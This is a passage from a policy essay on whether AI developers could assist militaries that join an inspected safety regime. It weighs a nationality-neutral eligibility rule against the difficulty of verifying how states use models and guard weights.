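Anthropic's recommendation about guarding model weights makes an exception for developers under a credible safety regime. Under a similar rule for armies, a developer could help any state that had joined such a regime and let inspectors check its compliance. Members might have to report their use of AI in weapons research, secure the models they use and keep people in control of weapons. If the Gulf state joined and the United States did not, the ministry would be eligible for help with the munition and the US Army would not.

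Under a rule that does not depend on nationality, states could qualify through their conduct, which they can't do under a rule about allies. A country that a developer now calls a rival would have a reason to open its laboratories. The nationality-neutral rule would also pass the exchange-of-roles test, since a Chinese developer could apply it to the United States in the same words.

But no such regime exists, and inspectors would struggle to run one. They can find a large data center, but they can't easily tell what its owner uses a model for, or whether someone has copied the weights to a site they don't know about. To check a rule about weapons research, they would need to enter the laboratories that armies guard most closely, and a dishonest inspector could take the designs back to their own country.

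Membership conditions would also have to cover more than AI safety. A state can secure its models perfectly, keep a person in charge of every missile and still invade its neighbor. If China and the United States both joined and developers then helped both armies finish the munition in 8 months, the regime would not slow the arms race it supervised. To slow it, members would have to agree on limits to the weapons themselves.
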